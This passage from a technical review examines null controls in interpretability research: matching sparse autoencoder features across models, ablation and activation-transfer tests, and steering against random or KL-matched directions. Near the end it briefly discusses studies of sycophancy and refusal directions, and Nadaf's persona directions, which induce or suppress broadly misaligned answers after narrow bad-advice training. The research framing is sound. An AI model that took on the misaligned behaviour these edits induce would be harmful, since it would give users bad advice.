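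The high decoder cosines are harder to explain. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is the trace of R divided by the number of dimensions, which was 0.0006 in Pythia. If R maps each feature to its counterpart, the two are almost perpendicular in the original coordinates, so their decoder directions shouldn't have a cosine of 0.91. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But each SAE learned its encoder and decoder from its own model's activations, so it's unclear why only the encoder would rotate.

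The decoders may match simply because the SAEs started from the same random values. If two copies of a starting direction drift independently during training, and each keeps a cosine of 0.95 with the start, their cosine with each other is about 0.95² = 0.90. The paper doesn't say whether the SAEs shared their starting values, so this is a guess. An easy check would be to retrain the SAEs from different starting values, or to compare each trained decoder with its own starting point.

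*Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's plain-language summary, recommends reporting decoder cosine alongside reconstruction before and after rotation. This is better than reporting cosine alone, but neither reconstruction score would reveal a shared starting point. The summary also says that a pair of large open models for which rotation fails to improve reconstruction would refute the rotation account. This test is rather lenient, since aligning the covariances might be enough to pass it.

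### SAEs with frozen random parts

Decoder directions can stay close to their starting values while an SAE improves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tracked one SAE during training on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

The study turns this observation into a null comparison by using three frozen baselines. In the first, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains normally. In the second, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The third freezes the encoder's directions instead, which largely fixes the contexts that activate each feature. The results below are for a common SAE design with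 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | Score for editing one fact without disturbing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also asked a language model to describe what activates each feature, then to use the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

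A soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching a particular target. By the tail formula from the previous section, the probability that a random start in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given direction is about exp(−2,304 × 0.8² / 2), or roughly 10⁻³²⁰. Even with 73,728 starts, the chance that any of them does is negligible. These SAEs must therefore get their scores by combining nearly random directions, so an accurate description of a feature is weak evidence that the model uses that feature's direction.

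Training appears to make some difference. In the study's significance tests, with three training seeds per condition, the fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't show equality, because three seeds can miss a moderate difference. The frozen SAEs are also only partly random, because their unfrozen parts are trained on real activations. For concept detection, the test picks the best of tens of thousands of features, which raises the score of any large dictionary.

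The study measured the quality of single SAEs and didn't match features between models. Using frozen SAEs as a null for matching, as Li did in the vision study, requires separate random starting values for all the SAEs, both the frozen ones and those being matched. Two frozen decoders with the same starting values would match perfectly. Two soft-frozen decoders that started from the same values and drifted independently could match at a cosine of around 0.8² = 0.64, above McCann's threshold of 0.5, despite learning almost nothing about feature directions.

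### Shifting one model's activity in time

Ordinary shuffling underestimates the similarity expected by chance in text and video, where neighbouring moments resemble each other. A feature for dialogue in a film stays active for many seconds, and two such features can overlap by accident much more than two series of independent numbers would. Shuffling breaks up these long stretches, so it does not account for this accidental overlap. A circular shift keeps the stretches intact by sliding one model's entire record along in time and wrapping the end round to the beginning. Each feature keeps its pattern, but the two models' records no longer line up in time.

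Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used this null in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* for three models that process video, sound and text. They trained an SAE on each model and selected the 184 to 190 features per model whose activity best tracked brain scans of people watching *Friends*. They then matched these features one to one by the absolute correlation of their activity over 13,383 time points. The average correlation was between 0.51 and 0.53 for the three pairs of models.

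Zhang and colleagues tried all 12,044 shifts between 5% and 95% of the record's length and solved the matching again for each, so the null scores came from the same search as the real score. The largest average for any shift was about 0.04, and the real score was more than 13 times as high. This gives the smallest p-value the test allows, 1/12,045. For comparison, the correlation between two unrelated series of 13,383 independent points has a standard deviation of about 0.009.

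The result rules out chance overlap between slowly changing signals, but that is a fairly easy alternative to rule out. All three models received the same episodes, so any two features that respond to speech, or to loud scenes, would match better than they would after shifting. Zhang and colleagues also drew 30 random sets of other SAE features from each model and matched those without shifting them. This null keeps the shared episodes and removes only the selection for brain alignment, and no random set reached the observed score.

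Even so, the selection itself produces some agreement. Two features that each correlate at 0.4 with the same brain signal, and have nothing else in common, correlate with each other at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Selection could explain all of the observed 0.5 only if the features correlated with the brain signal at about 0.7. That seems unlikely for single features, since the best full model in the study predicted brain responses at an average correlation of 0.38. A more serious problem is that the random sets weren't matched for how often or how strongly their features were active. Frequently active features may be easier to match, which could account for part of the difference.

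### Shared structure and individual pairs

The p-value of 1/12,045 applies to the average over nearly 190 pairs. An average of 0.53 could mean that every pair correlates at 0.53, or that half correlate at 0.90 and half at 0.16. In the second case, many matches would be poor, but the p-value would be the same. The Hungarian algorithm makes such a mix more likely because it also assigns partners to the leftover features.

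Groups of features in two SAEs can also span the same subspace even when no individual features match. Suppose two models use the same plane in their activations and share coordinates. One SAE describes the plane with two perpendicular directions, and the other uses the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each feature's best partner then has an absolute cosine of 0.71, which is far above anything a random dictionary produces in thousands of dimensions and above the 0.7 threshold in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. But each feature has a second candidate with the same score, so the data give no reason to prefer one pairing over the other. The models share the plane, but neither candidate is the same feature.

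Shuffled, shifted and untrained nulls can't detect this problem, because they remove the shared plane along with the pairing. The margin between a feature's best and second-best partners is more informative, and in the example it is zero. A large margin would at least show that one partner scores higher than the others, although both SAEs could still have learned the same direction for reasons unrelated to how the models use it. The SAE experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* found a similar gap for matches to concepts, where the association score rejected all 16 nulls but ablation supported only 45% of the features the score accepted.

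## Removing or transferring a matched feature

If two features correspond, removing either one should change the network in the same way, and swapping one for the other should change very little. Researchers can test both predictions by editing the network, which gives more evidence about what the features do than a similarity score does. These tests also need controls, but a control is informative only if it had some chance of passing, and several of the controls below had almost no chance.

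### Removing a feature and then its match

Li tested matches this way in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch. The three settings were layer 6 of DINOv2, layer 11 of SigLIP, and layer 11 of DINOv2 with SAEs of 3,072 features instead of 6,144. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair every sampled feature with a feature in each of the other four SAEs, based on cosine similarity between decoder vectors, which gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting.

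The test of a pair has three steps:

1. Subtract the first feature's term from every token at the chosen layer, run the remaining layers, and record the change in the encoder's output, δ.
2. Start again from the unedited layer, subtract the partner's term instead, and record the new change, δ′. The second SAE computes the partner's coefficients itself.
3. Add up the differences over 500 images that neither SAE saw in training.

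output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. A partner that produces the first change at half strength just passes.

| Pairs tested | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, half width | When Li chose the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched features | 304 of 2,560 | 1,057 of 2,560 | 1,790 of 2,560 | In advance |
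| Rescaled copy of the same SAE | 640 of 640 | 640 of 640 | 640 of 640 | In advance |
| Shuffled copy of the same SAE | 0 of 640 | 0 of 640 | 0 of 640 | In advance |
| Match in an SAE with random decoder directions | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 | In advance |
| Match in an SAE trained on Gaussian noise | Not trained | 0 of 2,560 | 1 of 2,560 | In advance |
| Permuted matches | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 | After seeing the results |

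The shares of matched pairs that passed were therefore 12%, 41% and 70%. These shares depend somewhat on the limit, which Li set at 0.25. With a limit of 0.1 they would be 8%, 34% and 61%, and with 0.5 they would be 16%, 46% and 75%. On another 500 images the counts were nearly the same (316, 1,045 and 1,783).

Li calls a match strong if the decoder cosine and the cosine between the encoder directions both exceed 0.7. The encoder directions determine how strongly each feature responds to a token. No weak match passed in any of the three settings, but many strong ones also failed, including 208 of the 512 (41%) at layer 6 of DINOv2. A strong match therefore doesn't guarantee that two features are interchangeable.

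Some replacements may have failed because the second SAE split the feature into several parts, so no single partner could replace it. Li checked this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the first feature's contribution. The number of passes rose only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852, so this kind of splitting explains few of the failures.

### How a match with a high cosine fails

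Li's formula from the first section gives the error at the edited layer, before any later layers run, and its derivation shows what else has to agree. On token t, the first feature contributes z_t d and its partner contributes z′_t d′, where d and d′ are unit vectors with cosine c. The squared difference between the contributions is

‖z′_t d′ − z_t d‖² = z_t² + z′_t² − 2c z_t z′_t

Summing over tokens and dividing by Σz_t² gives the formula, with r as the ratio of the features' overall strengths and ρ as the cosine between their coefficients:

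layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

In an image with three tokens, a pair of features with a decoder cosine of 0.98 might have strengths (4, 3, 0) for the first feature and (4, 0, 0) for its partner. The overall strengths are 5 and 4, so r = 0.8, and ρ = 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8. The layer error is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.39, which is too high to pass. The second token, where the partner is inactive, contributes 3² / 5² = 0.36 of this error, and would do so even if the directions agreed perfectly.

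For a given c and ρ, the formula gives the lowest error when r = cρ, where the error is 1 − (cρ)². This is below 0.25 only if cρ is above about 0.87, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.8 can't pass at the edited layer, even if its activity agrees perfectly.

Li added the layer error to the study after seeing the main results, as a fast way to predict the outcome of the output test. With the same limit of 0.25, it predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it took 0.01 seconds per pair beyond the shared computation, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test.

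The layer test can't completely replace the output test, so a researcher who cares about the final effect of an edit still has to run the later layers. Li used 250 new images to retest eight pairs on which the two tests had consistently given different results, and the results still clearly differed for one pair. Its layer error was 0.178 but its output error was 0.451, so the later layers turned a fairly small difference into a large one.

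### Whether Li's controls could have passed

The rescaled copy is a positive control that reorders an SAE's features and rescales their directions, then adjusts the encoder so that every feature's contribution stays the same. All of its pairs should pass, and they did. The shuffled copy keeps every decoder direction but gives each one the encoder weights of another feature. Every pair has a decoder cosine of exactly 1, yet none passed, which is direct evidence that matching directions is not enough.

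The SAEs with random decoder directions are a much easier control to beat. The base version of DINOv2 has 768 dimensions per token, and the formula for the largest chance cosine gives about 0.15 for 6,144 random directions. The lowest possible layer error for such a match is therefore about 1 − 0.15² = 0.98. It was almost certain that none of the 3,200 would pass, even with a far looser limit.

SAEs trained on Gaussian noise are a harder control because their directions can follow the directions in which the activations vary most. At layer 11 of DINOv2, one of 2,560 pairs passed. Li trained no such SAEs at layer 6, where the smallest share of matched pairs passed and this control would have been most useful.

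Both controls also differ from the trained SAEs in other ways. At layer 6, for example, the SAEs with random directions had 1,177 active features per token, compared with 552 in the trained SAEs. The permuted control avoids this problem by keeping the trained SAEs and giving each sampled feature another feature's partner. None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed, whereas the same features with their real partners passed in 54, 230 and 356 of 512 pairs. Li added this control after scoring the main comparisons, but the difference is too large for that timing to matter much.

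In the permuted control, the partner of a randomly chosen feature is usually a distant one. It probably points in a different direction and responds to different parts of the image, so it has little chance of reaching cρ = 0.87. The control shows that the pairing matters, but not that the chosen partner is better than the next most similar feature.

Li never scored the second-best match. The closest evidence comes from a search, in the setting used to develop the test, for the single feature in the second SAE whose contribution best approximated the first feature's. The features chosen this way passed 40.5% of the time, the same rate as the original matches. This suggests that the matching rule wasn't missing better partners, but it doesn't show whether the second-best match would also pass.

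That is a real possibility in some cases. Li's check on the rescaled copies found that the two most similar directions within a single SAE had a cosine of 0.88 at layer 6 of DINOv2, 0.98 in SigLIP and 0.96 in the half-width setting. Each setting therefore has at least one feature with a neighbour too close to rule out by direction alone. The neighbour would still need to be active on the same tokens, and SAE training somewhat discourages such duplication. Computing the layer error for every runner-up would settle the matter and take little compute. If many runners-up passed, a pass would mean that the second SAE has something equivalent to the feature, but not that the chosen partner is its unique counterpart.

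### Transferring whole states between models

A stricter test is to insert one model's activations into another. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M. The map scored very well on the usual measures. After scaling the activations to unit length, the average cosine between the translated and real states was about 0.97, and R² was 0.88.

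Zhang and Xin then ran both models on the same 396 questions, which each require combining several facts from a passage. They inserted the translated states into the larger model and counted how often its output contained the correct answer as a whole word or phrase.

| What they inserted into the larger model | Correct | Rival explanation that the condition addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | (baseline) |
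| Its own states (self-injection) | 8.8% | The insertion code itself does the damage |
| A small addition of the translated states | 9.3% | (test condition) |
| Translated states as replacements | 0.3% | (test condition) |
| The same replacements, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% | (test condition) |
| Zero vectors | 0.3% | Losing the original states is enough to cause the damage |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% | Any vector of the right length would work |
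| Translated states from a different question | 0.6% | Any translated state would work |

None of the transfers clearly helped. With the small addition, the model scored 0.4 percentage points above the baseline (95% interval −0.4 to 1.3). The replacements removed most of the model's already limited ability.

Self-injection left the score unchanged, so the insertion code didn't cause the failure. The zero vector gave the same score as the unscaled replacements because the translated vectors were so short. Their average length was about 0.85, compared with about 68.7 for the model's own states, so replacing a state with one of them was nearly the same as deleting it. The rescaled replacements are therefore the fairer test, and they did almost as badly.

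The random and shuffled controls are meant to rule out other explanations for a success, but here the replacements failed. Without any insertion, the model got 35 of 396 answers right. It averaged 3 with the rescaled replacements, about 2.3 with the shuffled ones, and 1 with the unscaled ones. Zhang and Xin interpret the poor score of the shuffled states as evidence that a translated state carries information about its particular question. But the correctly paired states also scored near zero, so the failure of the shuffled states can't support that conclusion.

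The parts of this result don't count equally against the match, and the lack of improvement is weak evidence. The smaller model read the same passage as the larger one, so it could add little information that the larger model didn't already have. Passing the smaller model's information on as text didn't help either (8.3%). The addition was also tiny, with a scale of 0.01. If this multiplied the unscaled vectors, the added part was about one eight-thousandth the length of the model's own state, and almost any vector would have left the score near the baseline. The study also has no positive control for improvement, such as inserting a state known to raise the score.

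The collapse under replacement is more informative. If the translated states were equivalent to the originals, the score would have stayed near 8.8%, as it did with self-injection. An average cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error about a quarter as long as the vector itself. Activations also often share a large common component, so a translated state might have a high cosine with the real state for the wrong question too. Zhang and Xin don't report this control. The R² of 0.88 is more reassuring, because matching a shared average doesn't raise it.

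The genuine maps in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did carry over the effects of edits, so none of this shows that linear maps between Pythia models are useless. But that test left most of the receiving model's state in place, which is much less demanding than replacing it.

### A recovered feature that is never active

SAE features are hard to test on real models because nobody knows the true features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used a toy network whose features are known. The network compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions, and after training it represents 22 of those features well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 directions on the compressed activations and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine with the closest decoder direction was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each of the 22 features alone in 500 samples, and checked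 whether the matched direction was ever active and what effect removing it had.

In a deliberately poor SAE, one feature had a cosine of 0.92 with its match and so counted as recovered. The matched direction was not active on any of the 500 samples, so removing it changed nothing.

This match may be due to chance. In 8 dimensions, a random direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with a given feature about once in 1,060 draws, so a dictionary of 128 random directions would "recover" about 11% of the features. Across three seeds, SAEs with these settings also recovered 11%. A random-dictionary control would have shown, before any ablation, that they did no better than chance.

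The paper's abstract describes up to 77% of recovered features as causally inert, which overstates how common the problem was. That figure represents 17 of the 22 matched pairs, but only one of the 17 reached the cosine of 0.90 needed to count as recovered. In a later rerun under stricter numerical settings, 3 of 18 recovered features in the poor SAE had inactive matches, as did 2 of 22 in a good one. Recovery also jumped from 11% to 18 of 22 with the same SAE settings, which is another reason not to rely on the exact counts.

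Chance can't explain the two cases in the good SAE, because their absolute cosines were above 0.999. The toy network stores some pairs of features in almost exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned a single direction for each of these pairs, and because SAE coefficients can't be negative, that direction is active for only one of the two features. The absolute cosine ignores the sign, so the direction counts as a match for both. Li's matching avoids this mistake by using the signed cosine.

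The opposite pairs also show that ablation and steering can give different results for the same match. Removing the matched direction had no effect on the inactive feature. But when Bal added a negative multiple of it, the network's output for one of these features rose 310 times as much as the average change in the others. The direction is useless for detecting the feature but very effective for producing it, so neither ablation nor steering results reliably predict the other.

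Bal then applied the method to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by handwritten prompts. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a match, and 1 of the 7 matched directions was never active on prompts about its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate. The same SAE direction was nearest to 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Shuffling the matches among those eight concepts would leave each with the same direction, so the match can't be specific to any one of them.

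### Replacing features across layers

The same idea applies to layers of a single model. If a feature in layer 12 corresponds to one in layer 13, replacing the second with the first should do little harm. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) used this test to compare several ways of matching features. The paper's own method compares the contexts in which two features are most active, rather than their decoder directions. For each feature, it takes the 500 tokens with the highest activations and looks up the target layer's activations on those tokens. It then measures how far apart the two features' clouds of points are.

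They evaluated 100 feature pairs per setting in two ways. A language model wrote a description of each feature and judged whether the descriptions in a pair were similar. Separately, the researchers replaced features in the later layer's SAE reconstruction with their matches from the earlier layer, and measured the model's loss at predicting the next token. The results for layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B were:

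| Matching method | Pairs judged similar | Loss after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts of strongest activity | 58.6% | 2.74784 |
| Gradient-based attribution | 27.2% | 2.74804 |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 20.4% | 2.74774 |
| Distance between decoder directions | 17.2% | 2.74781 |

Cao and colleagues take the consistently good losses as evidence that their matches share a functional role. But the four losses differ by only 0.0003, and the judge accepted just a fifth of the matches from the method with the lowest loss. Either the judge was wrong about most of these pairs, or the replacement test is barely sensitive to match quality. The second seems more likely, because SAE features are sparse and replacing a few of them leaves most of the reconstruction unchanged on any given token.

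The test does detect some bad matches in GPT-2. Between layers 5 and 11, matches from gradient-based attribution raised the loss to 3.955, while matches from the other methods gave losses between 3.800 and 3.810. Among those other methods, however, the share of pairs judged similar varied from 7% to 23%.

The main comparison has no row for randomly chosen matches or for deleting the feature without replacing it. If random matches on Gemma also gave a loss of about 2.748, the low losses would not be evidence of correspondence. Every candidate may pass here because almost any substitute would, which is the reverse of the problem in the Pythia study, where the candidate and the controls all failed.

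Random matches would be only a first step, since many SAE features are rarely active and replacing one with another may have no effect on most text. A substitute about as active as the claimed match would be a stricter control. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) included a comparison of this kind in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* when they ablated features trained to predict the next layer's features.

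## Steering and ablation compared with random and orthogonal directions

A direction matched to a concept, such as refusal or the Chinese language, has no partner feature whose effects can be compared with its own. Researchers instead test the match by steering with the direction or ablating it, usually with random directions as controls. These controls are informative only if the interventions are comparable in strength, which studies define in different ways.

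### Matching the dose

The simplest rule is to give the tested vector and its control the same length. Both then move the activations equally far, but they can still change the output by different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others.

In a pilot experiment, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered Gemma-4-31B while it wrote stories, using a direction that predicts events in which relationships between characters change. At the two highest strengths, both adding and subtracting the direction made every story degenerate so badly that the annotating model found no events in it. A random vector of the same length ruined none of the stories. Compared with that control, almost any change in behaviour would look specific to the direction, even though the edit had just broken the text.

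A stricter rule matches the change in the model's output, usually measured by KL divergence. For next-token probabilities p before the edit and q after it, this is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Luo and colleagues averaged it over neutral prompts to get a dose κ. For a small edit of length c along a unit vector v,

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

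F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to small movements at that layer, and vᵀFv is the sensitivity along v. The formula has no linear term in c because KL divergence has its minimum, and therefore zero slope, at c = 0.

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.05 along a learned direction and 0.0005 along a random one. At length 2, the learned direction has a dose of 0.1 and the random one 0.001. The random vector would need a length of 20 to reach a dose of 0.1, if the approximation still held for such a large edit.

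A behaviour score s changes by about c(v·∇s), where ∇s is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. Solving the first formula for c and substituting it gives

change in score ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

When κ is fixed, directions differ only in how much of their effect on the output is a change in the behaviour. A specificity test should compare that share.

Because the formula holds only for small edits, Luo and colleagues searched for each direction's length by measuring the KL divergence directly, and accepted values between 0.09 and 0.11. Random directions had substantial effects at this KL divergence. In Qwen3-14B, a direction for resisting sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) moved the behaviour score by 4.23. None of the 320 isotropic random directions matched it, but the top 5% moved the score by at least 2.35. The sycophancy direction did less well against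 the study's stricter controls.

KL matching can also make the random controls too easy to beat. Researchers usually measure the divergence on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, so they equalise the side effects of the two edits, not their total effects. The fewer side effects the tested direction has, the smaller the random edits must be to match it.

### Three families of controls at 109 settings

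*How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) uses both rules. It tests contrastive activation addition, which builds a direction by averaging the activation differences between answers that show a behaviour and answers that do not. The study covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It chose each layer and steering strength on validation data, with a limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks, and then froze those choices. This produced 109 distinct settings, each with three families of 20 controls:

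- **Equal length:** isotropic random directions at the same length and strength as the tested vector.
- **Label-shuffled:** directions built from the same pairs of answers, after swapping the labels within each pair with probability one half, and rescaled to the same length.
- **Equal KL:** random directions whose strength the study adjusted until their KL divergence was within 10% of the tested direction's, measured on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours.

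The outcome was the probability the model gave to the answer that shows the behaviour, out of two options. Steering with the real direction moved this probability the intended way by an average of 0.124 on held-out questions, while the average effect of every control family was close to zero. The near-zero averages are weak evidence of specificity, because a random direction r and its opposite −r are equally likely to be drawn, so their effects tend to cancel even when each is large. The spread of the controls is more informative, so the table gives the share of settings at which the real direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls.

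| Model | Settings | Equal length | Label-shuffled | Equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 90.6% | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 100% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| All | 109 | 96% | 72% | 84% |

With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile normally falls between the highest and second-highest control. Another random direction would exceed that percentile about 5% to 10% of the time, so as a group the real directions did far better than chance. The evidence at any single setting is much weaker, and the paper treats these percentages as descriptive. The 109 settings aren't independent tests, since they reuse 28 directions (one per model and behaviour) at different strengths and signs.

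The drop from 96% to 84% suggests that some of the wins over equal-length controls occurred because those controls had too low a functional dose. The KL matching was imperfect in Mistral, where 18% of attempts found no strength within the 10% tolerance.

The label-shuffled controls were the hardest to beat, probably because shuffling leaves much of the original direction in place. Luo and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-14B and found that a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and that the cosine strongly predicted the size of the effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* doesn't report the same cosines, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed for its four models.

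In all three columns, the real directions still have one advantage, because the study chose layers and strengths that suited them and the controls had to use the same layers. Testing on held-out questions removes gains that came from luck during selection, but a random direction might still have worked better at a different layer.

### A hand-built direction that did no better than random

Random directions did much better in an experiment that tuned their strength separately. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how language models track facts that differ between contexts, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. They built a steering direction from the difference between the average activations for the two contexts, and measured how often adding it switched the model's answer from one colour to the other.

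In Qwen2.5-3B, the hand-built direction switched 48% of answers. Steele and colleagues also tried 20 random directions of the same length, using the best strength for each from the same list of options. These switched 40% on average, with a band from 16% to 58%, so the hand-built direction did not stand out from the random ones.

The study also shows how misleading a single control can be. Three random draws at one layer, under an identical protocol, gave rates from 2% to 57%. The hand-built direction would seem 46 percentage points better than random if compared with the lowest of these, and 9 points worse if compared with the highest.

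Although the hand-built direction failed, other directions at that layer did control the answer. Steele and colleagues next used distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace while leaving the model unchanged. The method replaces one input's component in the subspace with another's, and training rewards swaps that change the answer as intended. On held-out items, swaps along the hand-built direction succeeded 58.3% of the time, the same as swaps along a random direction. The success rate was 88.3% with a single learned direction and 100% with a learned four-dimensional subspace.

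The comparison is still biased towards the learned subspace, since only that subspace was optimised for the outcome. A closer control would run the same training with scrambled target answers and test the result on held-out items. Transfer between contexts is a different kind of evidence against a chance fit. Steele and colleagues trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one type of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs and past events. In Qwen2.5-3B it switched 81% to 85% of answers on average, while random subspaces of the same size switched 28% to 38% across the three models tested.

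### Outcomes that any disturbance can produce

Itai and colleagues report the cleanest random-control results of the studies here. They built directions for three reasons a model might decline to answer: the question is ambiguous, it concerns something made up, or the request is harmful. In Qwen3-4B, adding or subtracting these directions in the middle layers changed how often the model declined. Random Gaussian directions of the same length had no clear systematic effect, although they ran this control once and the real directions three times. The model already declined every harmful request, so no control could have raised that rate.

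When control directions like these have little effect, they show that the orientation of the vector matters, but not which concept it represents. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for ambiguous questions, the model also stopped declining to say who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, a fictional country, and named an author. The direction may therefore represent declining to answer in general rather than ambiguity. Random directions would have equally little effect in either case.

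In other experiments the random controls also have some effect, and the result depends on which way the researcher steers. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered seven models between languages. At layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B, the language direction raised the share of Chinese characters in responses to English prompts to 99.4%, while a random vector of the same length raised it to only 2.7%. Steering the opposite way with the language direction cut the share to 0.1%, while the random vector left it at 86.6%, close to the 89.0% without steering.

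Both controls seem to have little effect in this model, but some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English when Srivastav added random vectors. These models may fall back on English when disturbed. Removing the language direction at the last layer of Qwen3.5-2B also reduced the share of Chinese characters to 17.6%, which Srivastav interprets as a fallback to English. However, a low share of Chinese characters could mean either fluent English or meaningless text in the Latin alphabet. Steering towards Chinese is therefore a more convincing test, because a general disturbance is unlikely to produce Chinese.

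The main experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* has a similar asymmetry. It compared the tested direction in OLMo-3.1-32B with a single random direction orthogonal to it, measuring the share of story events that changed relationships between characters. The changes below are in percentage points relative to no steering, with 100 stories per condition.

| Strength | Tested direction added | Tested direction subtracted | Orthogonal direction added |
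|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

Adding the orthogonal direction lowered the score by about a quarter as much as subtracting the tested direction did. The increases are harder to explain as a general disturbance, because this control lowered the score. The researchers never subtracted the orthogonal direction, so its effect is ambiguous. If subtracting it raised the score, the direction would happen to carry something relevant to relationships, but if that also lowered the score, it would be more likely that any disturbance makes such events rarer.

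### Why random directions are often easy to beat

A random direction is nearly orthogonal to any particular feature. In 5,120 dimensions, a random vector of length 20 typically has a component of only about 0.28 along the feature, compared with 20 for a vector of the same length that points along it. Small components along many features can still add up, but trained networks seem to suppress much of this kind of noise. In *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found regions of activation space where small changes barely affected the output, while the output changed much more sharply at the boundaries between regions.

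Such damping would be useful to a network that stores many features in overlapping directions, because each active feature adds a small unwanted component along the others. But it also makes random vectors a weak control. If the model damps most small random vectors, any direction it uses may have a larger effect than they do, including one that represents a different concept.

Nadaf's study of persona directions has this limitation, because its random control wasn't matched for how much the model uses the directions. Removing a random subspace during training left the rate of broadly misaligned answers at 0.993 of its original value (95% interval 0.924 to 1.070), so the control reproduced only 0.7% of the effect of removing the persona directions. The interval reflects variation between prompts, not between random subspaces, because Nadaf drew only one subspace.

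Nadaf also tested the reverse edit by adding the persona directions to the original model, which had received no bad advice in training. At the highest dose within the study's limit, this raised the share of broadly misaligned answers to 45.4%, and at least 98% of responses were still coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any dose. These results make it unlikely that the persona edit worked by damaging the model, but the equal-length control may again have had a much smaller functional dose.

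Removing the persona directions during training also had a side effect that the random control couldn't reveal: the model's score for the narrow bad behaviour it was meant to learn fell from 0.902 to zero. The edit may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice at all, instead of stopping narrow bad advice from spreading to other topics. However, the two outcomes come from the same alignment ratings, so they aren't independent evidence. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, while the model generated its answers, misalignment fell by 36%, and the random control had almost no effect (−1.6%). The directions therefore matter to a model that has already learned the behaviour, but they account for much less of it than the result from training suggests.

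### When random vectors do more damage

Random vectors can also be too disruptive, especially when a researcher lengthens them to match a KL dose. Most transformer layers rescale their input to a standard length before reading it. If an added vector is perpendicular to the original activations and ρ times as long, the original content shrinks after rescaling by a factor of

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

At ρ = 1, it keeps 71% of its original size, and at ρ = 3 only 32%. The steered activation may also lie outside the range that later layers received during training, where their response is hard to predict. A learned direction can cause the same problem. Srivastav found that strong steering in late layers caused some form of failure in all 20 combinations of model and steering direction that he tested across the full depth of the network. But a random vector may need to be much longer than a learned one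 to reach the same KL dose, so it can leave the normal range at a lower dose.

The effect of a destructive random control on a comparison depends on the claim. If the claim is that an edit preserves behaviour, as when a feature's match replaces it, such a control is very easy to beat. In Zhang and Xin's transfer experiment, random replacement states of normal length left the model with no correct answers, so doing slightly better meant little. If the claim is that an edit suppresses a behaviour, a destructive control may suppress it too and make a genuine direction look unspecific. Checking whether the control outputs are coherent helps to identify both problems. Building controls from differences between real activations, as Shih and colleagues did, also helps, although adding such a difference can still produce an unusual combination.

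### Edits through a dormant pathway

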